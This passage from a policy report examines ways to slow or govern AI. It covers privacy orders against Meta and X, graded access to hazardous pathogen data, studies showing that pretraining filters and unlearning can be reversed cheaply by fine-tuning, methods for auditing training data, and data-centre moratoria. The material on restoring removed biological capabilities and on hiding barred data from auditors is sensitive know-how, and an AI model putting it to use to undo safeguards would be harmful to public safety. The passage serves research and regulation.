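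The orders probably had a negligible effect on AI capability, because a developer that loses one country's posts loses only a small part of its general training text. Data protection law is therefore unlikely to delay AI development.

### Do the orders punish honesty?

Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, argued that the order against Meta would teach other companies to keep quiet. In Fortune's *Meta banned from mining data to train its AI models in Brazil* (2024), he said Meta was the only large technology company to announce clearly and in advance that it would train on its platforms' data, and that the ANPD had severely punished it for this.

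Two cases in Europe give the argument some support. Meta told its regulator about its plan and paused before training began. X opted its users in without telling them and trained on their posts for about 12 weeks before the DPC stopped it.

One reply is that the ANPD objected to how poorly Meta had informed Brazilians, who were told much less than Europeans. Informing people is a legal duty, and doing part of it does not excuse a company from the rest. Staying silent did not protect X either. It ended up in court in Ireland, gave a permanent undertaking where Meta only had to wait, and then received its own order in Brazil. Companies can also be penalised for being vague. In July 2026 the Garante penalised the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, partly because its privacy policy could lead Italians to think it was already training on their conversations when it was not (Mondaq's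 *When AI Meets Children*).

This reply works for companies that train on their own users' data, because they must publish a privacy policy that users and regulators can read. It is much weaker for a developer that collects data from the open web and says little about it. Lemos is right that such a developer runs less risk than Meta did. Regulators can narrow the difference by questioning all the large developers at once, as the DPC did with several companies this autumn, instead of waiting for one to announce its plans. To check the answers, regulators would need reliable ways to prove what a model was trained on.

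## Withholding hazardous data and proving that data was not used

A single collection of pathogen data might give a model a dangerous ability, whereas one person's posts rarely change what a model can do. Some researchers therefore want to restrict such collections before developers obtain them. Like data protection regulators, these researchers need a way to check that nobody has trained a model on the restricted data.

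### Why some biological data is hazardous

Chatbots learn about viruses mostly from general text. Specialised biological models train on DNA or protein sequences instead, and learn which sequences are plausible and which mutations a protein is likely to tolerate. To connect a pathogen's genes with its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads, a model may also need laboratory measurements, which biologists call functional data.

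Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that functional data adds most to the danger, because cells and whole organisms are so complex that it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will spread. Finding out requires experiments, which take money and expertise. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, also called functional data a current barrier to more capable models, though they noted that automated laboratories can do a growing share of the experiments. The assumption that genomes alone are not enough may not hold. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues concede that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise their proposal if models can generalise that far.

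According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the US National Academies found in 2025 that no available AI tool could design a completely new virus, and they knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Within months, researchers had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers started from a known virus, so their work did not strictly refute the finding, but the finding describes the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date.

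### Proposals for graded access

At a conference in 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons. The meeting marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA. Bloomfield and colleagues then developed a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL).

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
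|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who used what |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
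| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

In the secure environments, scientists would submit code to run on the data and receive only results that somebody had checked. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. Anyone who trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to leave its weights in the secure environment. Such systems are expensive, and few have the computing power for large training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

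The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data and refusals are hard to appeal. The NIH could issue a first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act, but its rules usually bind only those it funds.

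None of the levels has an expiry date. The board would revisit the details regularly, and policymakers would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the *Science* article that presents the policy, also asks governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. Neither the policy nor the article sets an interval for these reviews or a test for releasing data outside such outbreaks. Hazardous measurements don't necessarily become safer with age, so a cautious board could keep almost everything closed.

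NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead grades access to the finished tools by risk, which would cover models that developers have already trained. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, suggests managed access to American biological data more generally, and is at least as concerned that scientists cannot combine data scattered among institutions.

### What a model loses without the data

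In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of data filtering on chatbot-style models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For others, a filter first searched the text for terms on a list of suspect biological vocabulary. The strong version dropped every document with enough of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A milder version, applied to the last stage of training, used a small classifier to choose which of those documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

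The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge. On questions about biology related to weapons, they did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately, though they did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice test was flawed, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

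They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, a much shorter second round of training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so the filter is ineffective if a model can search the web. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such passages together.

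In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous data and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Removing whole medical documents left the largest model with the medical ability of one trained on a thirtieth of the compute. Removing only the medical tokens within each document left it with the ability of one trained on a seven-thousandth. If methods improve threefold a year, the delay formula for chips converts these reductions into delays of about three and eight years, which apply only while the data stays out.

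### Whether the ability comes back

Developers of biological models have already withheld data voluntarily. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but excluded viruses that infect humans or other complex organisms, as Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* explains. When the developers prompted it to generate such viruses, the output was random, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. But anyone can download Evo 2's weights and train it further.

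Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape immunity, although it had not been trained on that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning had restored only a weak ability, and a determined user would have done better with an existing specialised tool, which scored 0.8. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a larger effect on a related task. The correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The improvement carried over to closely related viruses but much less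 to distant ones.

Neither experiment could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models from scratch, with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, their score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the two groups had nearly equal gains of 0.231 and 0.232.

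Training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Even for the largest model, this took less than US$80 of H100 time, under half a per cent of the compute used to train it. The cost rises with model size, so by extrapolation it may become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predict, not how much harm someone could do with them.

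Two of their results still favour the graded-access proposals. The loss was mostly limited to the virus families whose data they had removed, so the models needed that data and could not infer it from other families. A narrow filter also caused much of the loss. In the second-largest models, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the loss only 1.6-fold.

The $80 doesn't include the cost of finding the data, because the sequences are public. Where data isn't public, that cost can be far higher than the cost of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost about US$50 in computing, whereas the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests it drew on had cost over US$200,000 to build. Filtering hazardous data out of one model's training data therefore achieves little if anyone can still obtain it and train the model on it. Withholding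 the data looks more promising, at least against people who cannot repeat the experiments that produced it.

### Lost science and data already public

Restrictions on pathogen data could slow the response to the next outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposed controls, suggests that they might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected antibodies. The exemption for outbreaks is meant to prevent this, but it would help less in the first weeks, when scientists have the most to learn and officials may not yet have recognised a significant outbreak. An exemption that began automatically with the first reported cluster of human cases would address more of this concern.

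*Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and fighting epidemics. Supporters reply that they would restrict only a narrow band of new data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access," but that nobody should post such data where downloads are anonymous, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). The supporters' reply is convincing for BDL-3 and BDL-4 but less so for BDL-1, which includes new genome sequences of any virus that infects animals or plants, and so covers much of what public health agencies share every day. Managed access is a light restriction, but a laboratory in a poor country may still find it harder to get an account than to download a file.

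Restricting new data can limit what future models learn, but the proposals do nothing about data already on the internet or the abilities it provides. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall this data, and supporters treat that as a reason to act before laboratories publish larger and better collections. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports doubts that excluding data would limit dangerous abilities much, since design methods often use unrelated or widely available data. Maiwald and colleagues found that exclusion did limit them considerably in protein models of up to 3 billion weights, but the question remains open for larger models.

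States can do the experiments that produce hazardous data themselves. A RAND report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* concludes that access controls may stop individuals with few resources but not well-funded groups, and recommends adding ways to detect misuse. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says filtering data slows or deters people with moderate resources but doesn't block them. AI agents that write code reduce the skill and time needed to fine-tune a biological model.

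### What developers have to publish

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked. Two laws now require some disclosure about training data.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers list the main public datasets and the top 10 per cent of website domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15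 million, whichever is higher.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law itself sets no penalty for developers who fail to comply.

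These summaries can expose a developer that lists a barred source, but they do little to show that a developer did not use one. A small site can supply hazardous measurements without reaching the top 10 per cent, and a general range for the number of data points can hide a few hundred genomes. The European rule may not cover DNA models at all, because the Commission's guidelines concentrate on models that generate language, images or video. Developers also write the summaries themselves, so somebody has to check them against the records.

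### Auditing the records

An auditor can search the stored training data for the barred source, but this is slow even when a court orders it. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided before OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search results on one machine in November 2024. A search also covers only the data that the developer hands over, so a developer can cheat by leaving out a folder.

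*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof of training data for checking that the records match the model. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training data in order, the code, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy. The two never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor must allow a margin of error.

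Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original. A test that needs less computation relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on data it has just seen. If the model shows no such improvement on data in the transcript, the developer probably never used that data. This exposes sources that a developer listed but did not use. An auditor looking for barred data must instead find sources that the developer used but did not list, and small additions of this kind are the hardest to catch.

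Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies and hides the barred data in four of the intervals, roughly the share of compute that restored the largest protein model. If the auditor repeats 100 intervals at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the four is

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 per cent,

at a tenth of the cost of the whole training run. The auditor must also confirm that the model customers use is the one at the end of the transcript, since a developer could fine-tune it afterwards.

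Developers dislike showing outsiders their data and weights. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show that a training step was done correctly without revealing either, but producing them is far too slow for large models. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with only 10 million weights.

Proving that a developer did not use data is easier if the data was never public. If every copy of a BDL-4 collection is kept in a secure environment that logs each user, a developer who does not appear in the logs very probably did not train on it. Logs cannot show this for sequences that anyone has been able to download for years. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest adding watermarks and decoy records, which could help trace a leak to its source, though they warn that watermarks do not yet reliably survive editing.

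### Testing the model itself

If no records are available, an outsider can test whether the model behaves as if it had seen a text. These membership inference tests rely on models' tendency to predict text better after training on it. Researchers score a test by how often it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Tests of whether a particular text was used in training work poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several on models with up to 12 billion weights and found that most did barely better than guessing. A model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on it. Hayes and colleagues (2025) built a much stronger test, which compares the model with many others, some trained with the text and some without. Under realistic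 conditions its AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, was still below 0.7. Hardly any outsider could afford to train the comparison models.

Some earlier tests had looked better because of a design mistake. They compared old texts from the model's training data with texts too new to be in it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that one could outperform such tests without using the model at all, for instance by looking for dates in the text.

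Tests of whether a model trained on particular data work better on a whole collection than on one text. Maini and colleagues (2024) combined many weak signals and correctly identified which parts of a public dataset a model had trained on, with no false accusations. However, their threshold would allow up to one false accusation in ten, which is too many to justify a fine. The method also needs similar texts that the model certainly was not trained on, such as an author's unpublished drafts.

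Data owners can test whether a model was trained on their data, with a known false positive rate, by planting a marker. They write 1,000 random sentences, publish one with the data and keep the other 999 secret. If a model never saw the data, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it will rate the published sentence as the most likely of the 1,000. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accepts this kind of evidence, along with long verbatim passages that the model could not have produced by chance. But models may not memorise the marker. Meeus and colleagues (2024) reached a score of 0.75 only with long sequences repeated 1,000 times, and developers routinely remove repeated text.

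The tests should work better on a small, specialised collection that a developer has trained a model on many times. In the experiment by Black and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered Evo 2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next letter, from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viral genomes used for fine-tuning, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on comparable genomes it had not been trained on. A regulator who already held the genomes would have a good chance of noticing such a difference.

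All these tests are better at proving that a source was used than that it was not. Suppose a test detects a barred source in 20 per cent of the models that used it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that did not. If a regulator initially thinks a model is as likely as not to have used the source, a positive result raises that probability to 95 per cent, while a negative result lowers it only to 45 per cent. A negative result would be as convincing as a positive one only if the test detected about 95 per cent of the models that used the source, and no known test of large language models comes close to that for a single text.

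A developer may also have used the material without knowing it. Other websites had republished much of the *New York Times* text that Fan and colleagues tried to filter out, and a model can pick up the content of a barred source through distillation. The rule therefore has to specify whether it forbids the files, copies of them, or anything derived from them. An honest developer can prove much less about derived material than about the files themselves.

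### Deletion, retraining and unlearning

If a regulator proves that a developer used barred data, deleting the files is the cheapest remedy, but it leaves the model unchanged. When Anthropic settled a copyright case over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay US$1.5 billion and destroy the files, but it kept its models.

Regulators can also make a company delete the model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with the face recognition models that Everalbum, a photo app, had built with users' pictures. A small company with a simple model may be able to bear this, but a large developer would lose the whole value of the training run. Deletion would also not remove copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

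Retraining without the barred data is the surest way to get a clean model. Retraining a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about US$64,000, assuming an H100 costs US$4 an hour and works at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed. A model that took 10^26 operations would cost about US$280 million to retrain and would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month. Developers can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data among many small models that vote on each answer, so that they have to retrain only one. Bourtoule and colleagues, who proposed this in 2019, made removal 4.6 times as fast on a simple dataset of shopping records. The method does not suit large language models, which owe much of their ability to learning from all the data together.

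Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by further training, which costs a tiny fraction of what retraining from scratch would, but it mostly hides the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other removed facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Rathi and Radford found that filtering data before training was ten times as resistant to such attacks as one of the best unlearning methods. Unlearning may still be a reasonable stopgap for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where users cannot fine-tune it freely, but it is a bad remedy for weights that anyone can download.

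Some researchers also train models so that knowledge of a hazardous subject collects in a small group of weights, which the developer can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer must decide before training which data is hazardous, and guard the complete model for as long as it exists.

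## Moratoria on building data centres

In a data-centre moratorium, a government stops issuing permits for a set time to projects above a chosen power threshold while it studies their effects or writes new rules. Existing data centres keep running, and projects that already have their permits can usually go ahead. Because large data centres take years to plan and build, a moratorium mainly reduces compute that would have come online a year or more later.

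Most moratoria aim to protect electricity bills, water and land, and few mention the risks of AI. Their thresholds reflect these aims. New York's freeze, for example, covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more. A 49-megawatt data centre would fall below that threshold but could hold about 37,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed, these chips would take about 40 days to complete 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS formerly used to identify the most advanced models. Voters do connect their views of data centres with their views of AI. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

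### New York's order and the stricter bill

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to freeze permits for large data centres. In Executive Order 62, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental regulator to set aside permit applications for building or expanding any data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that neighbouring sites count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a project in two. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and applications that the regulator had already declared complete.

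The New York order also covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgement. A project that needs only routine registration or local approval can still go ahead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) therefore warns against calling the order a blanket ban on construction.

Hochul describes the freeze as lasting a year, but the order sets no such limit. The freeze lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental study, which has no deadline. Phillips Lytle (2026) points out the mismatch between the order and the press release, and Davis Polk tells its clients that their applications are on hold indefinitely.

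The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026). For one year, it would stop the regulator from issuing any approval to data centres of 20 megawatts or more, unless construction had already begun. Utilities would have to charge large data centres separately, so that other customers did not pay for the power lines and pipes that serve them. Large data centres would also have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026).

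The bill gives the state 18 months to finish its environmental report but freezes permits for only 12, so the freeze could end six months before the report is finished. Under the order, the freeze cannot end before the study is finished, but nothing forces the state to finish it.

Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, prefers the order to the bill, and its president called the order “pretty moderate” (WXXI News, *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026). Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that supporters rallied for the bill on 2 December.

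The order has not yet produced final rules. In September the state issued a draft plan for its study. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) lists water, air quality, noise and public health among the subjects. But according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), 24 groups, including the environmental law organisation Earthjustice, complained in November that the plan dealt mainly with how data centres connect to the grid. A technical conference is due by the end of December, and a white paper on connecting large power users by 12 February.

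### Maine's veto over one project

Maine nearly acted first. In April 2026 its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have stopped the state and its municipalities from permitting data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. The bill would therefore have blocked local permits, which New York left open to developers.

The bill also had a better timetable. A 13-member council would have studied where data centres should go and reported by 1 February 2027. Mondaq notes that the report was to include any legislation the council proposed. Lawmakers would then have had nine months to pass it before the freeze ended.

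Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April because it did not exempt a US$550 million data centre planned for a closed paper mill in Jay. In her veto message, she called a moratorium “appropriate” and said she would have signed the bill with that exemption (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

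A few months later the developer dropped the project. WSHU's *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center* (2026) reports that the project came back in November. In a filing, the developer said it had followed an advisory council's draft recommendations as closely as possible. Mills had set up the council after the veto, so Maine got its study without the moratorium, though the recommendations are not yet binding. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said that Jay should not be a “testing ground” (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).

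### A national freeze until Congress regulates AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is one of the few proposals aimed directly at AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June. Sanders's office presents the bill as a pause in AI development “to ensure the safety of humanity” (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

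A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt new AI data-centre projects across the United States until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. That law would also have to expressly end the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, so strong safety rules alone would not lift it. Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers* adds that the safeguards would have to cover jobs, electricity costs and the environment as well as safety, and that the bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. The export limits are meant to stop companies from moving chips abroad.

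The condition puts pressure on the technology industry, which would need an AI law before it could build new data centres. It also means a deadlocked Congress could prolong the freeze for years. This is hypothetical for now, since the Associated Press judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either house (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, has since endorsed a federal moratorium, but most congressional Democrats have not (Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026)).

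| Measure | What it covers | When the freeze ends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | Discretionary state permits, 50 megawatts or more | When the state finishes its study | In force |
| New York bill | All approvals by the environmental regulator, 20 megawatts or more | After one year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Maine bill | State and local permits, 20 megawatts or more | 1 November 2027 | Vetoed |
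| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI data centres nationwide | When an AI law expressly ends it | In Congress, unlikely to pass |

### Local freezes and the courts

Towns and counties have gone much further than the states. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres, as of August 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by then at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

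Some of these freezes are short, such as the 90-day one that Denton, Texas, approved this month. Others have been extended. Marietta, Georgia, began with six months and has just added a year. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027*, the city wants to hear from residents and check the limits of local utilities. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest market, has 245 data centres built or under construction, and stopped taking new applications for 12 months from 15 September. The county expects data centres to provide 40 per cent of its revenue in 2027, and will need several more months after the freeze to work through the backlog, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*.

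More states may follow New York. Oregon's governor has asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a de facto moratorium according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to issue an order on her first day in office.

Developers have begun to sue over moratoria, and the first case ended in the developer's favour. Hill County, the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for US$100 million in damages, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. According to Mondaq, the county replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers, and the developer dropped the case in return for US$100,000 in legal fees. No court ruled on the argument, but a rural county can hardly risk a claim of that size.

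Two other cases raise different objections. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer claims a vested right to build, meaning that a later rule cannot take away its permission. It says it had already spent more than US$11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in writing that the zoning allowed it. In Imperial County, California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre argues that an emergency freeze requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition is not such a threat. At a hearing in July, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it feared.

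Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says that there is still little case law on data-centre freezes, but that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent local ban on a lawful use of land. That gives local governments a legal reason to call a restriction temporary, whatever they hope to do afterwards. New York's order could also be challenged. Davis Wright Tremaine questions whether a governor can suspend permits without formal rulemaking, and whether developers who have invested heavily have vested rights.

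### Singapore and Johor

None of the American freezes has lasted long enough to show what happens afterwards, so the best evidence comes from abroad. Singapore stopped releasing land for new data centres in 2019 but allowed projects it had already approved to continue. Data centres used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020.

Singapore's government announced in January 2022 that it would lift the pause, then held a competition for 60 megawatts of new capacity. Bidders had to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less, meaning that at least one of every 1.3 units of electricity a site draws reaches the computers. In 2023 the government chose four winners, including Microsoft and a consortium with ByteDance, and gave them about 80 megawatts between them. A year later it promised at least 300 megawatts more, but continued to ration capacity according to each project's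 efficiency.

Meanwhile, construction grew rapidly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, including sites still planned or under construction. That increase is about 16 times the capacity Singapore awarded in its competition.

A large part of the growth in Johor's data centres was probably displaced from Singapore. Johor is close enough to serve Singaporean customers with little delay, so it was an obvious alternative for operators who could not build in the city. But Johor also has cheaper land and power, the AI boom raised demand everywhere after 2022, and Chinese companies wanted to rent chips outside China. Johor then introduced restrictions of its own. In 2024 it set up a committee to screen applications, which rejected nearly 30 per cent of them in its first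 months.

### Dublin and the Netherlands

Ireland limited grid connections instead of building permits. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to favour data centres that were outside congested areas and could generate their own power or reduce their demand when supply was short. EirGrid then stopped offering new connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume until about 2028.

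Data centres' share of Irish electricity still rose, from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Companies with existing connection agreements were using more of the capacity they had already been granted. Some developers applied to connect to the gas network instead, so that they could generate electricity on site.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the standstill with a national policy. Companies can build data centres again if they provide generation or storage that matches the centres' demand, on site or nearby. New renewable projects in Ireland must eventually supply 80 per cent of the centres' annual electricity use. It is unclear how much investment left Ireland in the previous four years, because companies choose among many European sites and rarely explain why they rejected one.

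Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in July 2019 and lifted the pause a year later. Amsterdam then confined them to certain districts, capped growth at about 670 megawatts by 2030 and set a stricter efficiency standard than Singapore's. The grid still reached capacity, and in 2025 the city decided to refuse new data centres until at least 2030.

The Dutch government imposed a separate nine-month freeze in February 2022, after protests against a huge Meta campus planned at Zeewolde. The freeze covered sites of more than 10 hectares that would draw 70 megawatts or more. Two municipalities in the north, where Google and Microsoft already had data centres, were exempt, and national rules later made the arrangement permanent. Meta abandoned the Zeewolde plan in 2022 and announced a large campus in Spain the same year, but the timing does not prove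 that the Spanish campus replaced the Dutch one.

### Time to write rules, and something to bargain with

These cases support the claim that a pause gives governments time to write rules. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands all adopted stricter rules, although Ireland took four years. In the United States, Mondaq advises developers to worry less about the pause than about the requirements a government adopts during it.

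A freeze also stops developers from getting projects approved under the old rules. Carrie Hamblen, a state senator in New Mexico, said in KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) that developers rush into communities before laws exist to govern them. Her district is near Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. A freeze can prevent this rush only if it starts quickly. New York's order took effect the day Hochul signed it, and Loudoun backdated its freeze, but a bill that spends months in a legislature gives developers a reason to hurry.

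But a government can write rules without a freeze. Since September, Massachusetts has refused state permits to data centres above 25 megawatts unless the developer signs a community benefits agreement and meets state standards (National Law Review, *Massachusetts Conditions Large Data Center Permits on Community Agreements*). California passed seven laws that month on data centres' electricity, water and environmental review (Mondaq, *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers*). Maryland's governor ordered a common review process (CBS News, *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*). A freeze seems most useful where many applications are waiting and rules will take a long time. New York had about 30 applications waiting, and requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to its grid (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed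 Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

A moratorium may end before new regulations are ready. Lawmakers in New Mexico are discussing an 18-month moratorium, but one of the people drafting the rules expects rulemaking to take 18 to 24 months. Micaela Lara Cadena, who first proposed the moratorium there, also fears that late converts to the idea will use it to weaken the regulations that follow.

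Supporters also expect a freeze to strengthen communities' bargaining position. In September New York advised local governments to ask developers for at least US$1 million in community investment per megawatt (CNA, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*), or US$50 million for the smallest project under the freeze. A megawatt supports about 750 H100s, which cost around US$20 million at US$25,000 to US$30,000 each, so the payment would equal about 5 per cent of the cost of the chips alone. A developer that badly wants the site could probably afford it. However, the payment is only a recommendation, and the large developers have not said whether they will make it.

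### Where the compute goes instead

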